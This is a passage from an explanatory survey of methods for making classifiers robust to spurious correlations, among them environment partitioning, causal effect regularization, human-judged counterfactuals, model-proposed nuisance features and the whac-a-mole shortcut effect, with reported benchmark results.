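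Locatello and colleagues prove that unlabelled data don't determine what the separate features are, and Lin and colleagues prove that even with labels and perfectly separated features, the data don't determine which feature is causal. The proof that contrastive training isolates content is consistent with both theorems, because whoever chooses the augmentation has already decided what counts as style.

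More data removes accidental correlations. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate that an irrelevant two-valued feature takes the same value in all $n$ examples of a rare class with probability $2^{1-n}$. With ten examples this is about 0.2%, so roughly 2 of 1,000 irrelevant features would do so by chance. With twenty examples, probably none would. The correlation between colour and label in the shape model is not accidental, so it remains in a dataset of any size.

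### Records of where the data came from

If we know which half each example came from, we can distinguish the two models, because only the causal feature matches the label equally often in both halves.

Few datasets come with such neat divisions, but many include a date, a place or other background information. Lin and colleagues developed a method, also called ZIN, that uses this information to divide the data into groups where the spurious correlations differ as much as possible. It then penalises a classifier for relying on them. They prove that it finds the causal features under two main conditions, along with some technical ones:

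- Once we know the causal features, the background information tells us nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the background information changes its relationship with the label.

They also prove that the method can fail if either condition doesn't hold. The first condition excludes background information that directly causes the label or results from it. Checking this requires some knowledge of the causal graph, though less than listing the nuisance features would.

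One test used satellite data to identify types of land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Plain training gave 58.3% accuracy. Using latitude and longitude as the background information raised accuracy to 66.1%, while climate records raised it only to 62.5%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the first condition, since climate helps predict what grows in a place.

Another test involved detecting smiles in celebrity photographs when smiling was correlated with gender. Plain training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test setting. ZIN didn't use gender labels but had other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Its accuracy was still 47.6% with one annotation, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which a smile can produce, so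 ZIN may tolerate some violation of the first condition.

### Estimates of causal effects

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, start from a list of recorded attributes without saying which are spurious. They estimate how much changing each attribute would change the label:

$$TE_a = P(Y = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) - P(Y = 1 \mid do(a = 0))$$

They then train the classifier so that changing the attribute in the input changes its prediction by the same amount. For a spurious attribute the true effect is zero, so the prediction should not change.

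The estimate needs causal assumptions. It is sufficient that the label depends only on the visible input, as when an annotator reads a text, and that there is a way to generate inputs with the attribute set by intervention. A particular causal graph is also sufficient if the dataset records every attribute that affects the label. Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee for anticausal data.

In both models, among digits of the same shape, the probability of label 1 is 0.60 higher for green digits than for red ones. An estimator that compares digits of the same shape would therefore put the effect of colour at 0.60 in both models, but the true effect is 0 in the shape model and 0.70 in the colour model.

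Errors also grow as the correlation that the method is supposed to correct gets stronger. The table shows the more elaborate of the study's two estimators applied to attributes whose true effect is zero. The percentages show how often the spurious attribute agreed with the label or, in the artificial texts, with the confounder.

| Data | 50% agreement | 80% agreement | 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
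| Artificial text, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Artificial text, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Rotated digits | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Kumar and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that the estimates need not be accurate, as long as the spurious attributes have sufficiently smaller estimated effects than the causal ones. In their main experiments, changing the spurious attribute affected the resulting classifiers' predictions less than it affected those of classifiers from the other methods, including on tweets where the attribute was the author's race. The approach is therefore more robust than the table suggests, but someone still has to decide which attributes to record.

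### People who judge edited images

A person may be unable to list the nuisance features but still recognise one when it changes. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use this ability in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. A generator alters each training image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a "teacher" judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the classifier was relying on something irrelevant. The altered image is added to the training data with its correct label, and the classifier is trained again.

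One dataset contains microscope images of follicles in rat ovaries. The number of surrounding cell layers distinguishes growing follicles from primordial ones, but growing follicles are also usually larger. If the generator enlarges a primordial follicle and the classifier then labels it as growing, a biologist can see that the cell layers haven't changed and recognize size as a nuisance feature, even if nobody suspected it beforehand.

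The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. Each classifier had about 1,000 to 1,500 images, and the spurious correlation was very strong in the first four datasets.

| Method (accuracy, %) | Grey squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Tumours | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Random changes by a generator | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
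| Best of four methods that know the spurious feature | 78.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Judged counterfactuals | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

The main weakness of this evidence is that in most experiments the teacher was another classifier trained on extra data without the artificial spurious correlation. Anyone with such data could train on them directly. People were the teachers only for the grey squares with a weaker correlation. They also improved the classifier, but less than the artificial teacher did.

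As a control, Bender and colleagues used a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random, and accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, but the control shows only that wrong labels ruin the method, as they would most methods. The second row of the table is better evidence that the extra images alone don't explain the gains, because that experiment used the same kind of generator without a teacher.

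The method also depends on a generator that can change the feature in question. With one older generator, accuracy on the grey squares stayed at 51.1%, and with another, accuracy on the tumour images fell to 48.4%.

### People who name hidden variables

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) addresses features that the dataset doesn't record. Obesity generally predicts heart disease, but a model that learns this may fail at a clinic with many smokers, who are often thin but at high risk. The researchers show people a training example with its label and ask for additional reasons why the two might go together. For a thin patient with heart disease, someone might write "smoker".

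The training method then uses these answers to identify similar examples and tries to keep the error low even if some kinds of example become much more common. The finished model doesn't need the answers. This approach obtains the same kind of knowledge as augmentation, but without editing inputs.

Srivastava and colleagues' method assumes that the probability of the label, given both the input and the hidden variable, stays the same. It also assumes that people's guesses about the hidden variable resemble its true values. They report improvements of 5–10% on digits with a hidden rotation and 1.5–5% on records of police stops in New York, where location was the confounder.

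### Models that propose spurious features

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for nuisance features in text. It trains several classifiers and finds the words that most affect each one's predictions. It treats these words as causal if they are important for a majority of the classifiers, and as spurious if they are important for only a minority. A language model then rewrites each text to reverse its label while keeping the spurious words.

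This assumes that different classifiers learn different shortcuts. If most of them learned that "horror" means a bad review, the method would count "horror" as causal. On the two-model digits, every well-trained classifier would rely mainly on colour, so agreement between them would not help identify the causal features.

The method raised BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 95.4% on film reviews and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. Having a language model choose the words instead gave slightly lower scores, 94.4% and 90.6%. AugGPT, which rewrites texts with a language model without identifying spurious words, reached 88.7% on MNLI, so much of the gain on MNLI may come from the rewriting. AugGPT reached only 92.2% on film reviews, so the choice of words or the reversed labels probably mattered more there.

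*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a classifier's mistakes to look for nuisance features. One model captions the images that the classifier gets wrong or has difficulty with, and also those it confidently gets right. A language model turns the differences between the two groups of captions into suggested features, such as "forest background", and the program edits the images to check whether each one affects the classifier. The language model also discards suggestions about the object itself. This step relies on outside knowledge, because the classifier's errors can't show whether a feature belongs to the object.

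The system usually named the right features but had more trouble editing them. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 74.1% with plain training and 80.0% with generated edits. It rose to 93.5% when the system could choose from exact edits designed for the benchmark. Generated edits didn't help in recognising blond hair, where gender was the spurious feature.

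### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

An incomplete list of nuisance features is a problem because reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others, as *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found. A classifier might have two shortcuts for recognising a volleyball, the court and the players. The paper's UrbanCars benchmark has two known shortcuts, since both the background and a second object in the picture are correlated with the type of car.

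Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature votes for a label. A feature that matches the label with probability $p$ in training has a vote of strength $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the car's body matches the label in 88% of training examples, the background in 95% and the second object in 82%. Their votes then have strengths of about 2, 3 and 1.5. The classifier is right when the total vote for the correct label is positive. The table assumes that the body always points to the correct label.

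| Features randomised in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Object | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Background | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Randomising only the object makes the classifier wrong whenever the background is misleading, even though it classified those cases correctly before. Previously, the body and the object together outweighed the background. In this model the background's weight hasn't changed, but the body alone isn't enough to outweigh it.

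Alavi found the same effect in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Another test used eight artificial shortcuts. Randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

Ordinary tests can miss this damage. According to the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, evaluations usually check whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts, which doesn't show whether the model now uses meaningful features.

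### What partial knowledge can achieve

Even so, a partial list can be worth using. Alavi proves that in the linear model, randomising another nuisance feature never lowers worst-case accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for particular groups. In the table, randomising the object raises the worst total from −2.5 to −1, and randomising the background alone raises it to 0.5, which makes every total positive. The list therefore doesn't have to be complete if it includes the strongest shortcuts.

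The bird photographs followed this pattern. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 85.8% with only the watermark randomised, to 93.4% with only the background randomised, and to 98.2% with both.

These gains depend on the edits preserving the label. When Alavi randomised only the background but let 5% of the edits replace the bird with a bird of the other class, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Partial knowledge of the nuisance features must therefore be correct about the features it covers, as the experiments with rotated animals also showed.

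People often have knowledge of this kind. A pathologist knows that the strength of a dye doesn't make tissue cancerous, and a hospital knows which caregiver wrote each note. Stating such a fact is much easier than specifying the whole task. We can say in one sentence that the grass around a cow doesn't matter, but to describe what makes a cow a cow we would have to cover every breed, pose and angle. The model can learn the rest from labelled examples. In the shape model, using only the knowledge that colour is irrelevant raises test accuracy from 10% to 75%, the highest that the noisy labels allow.
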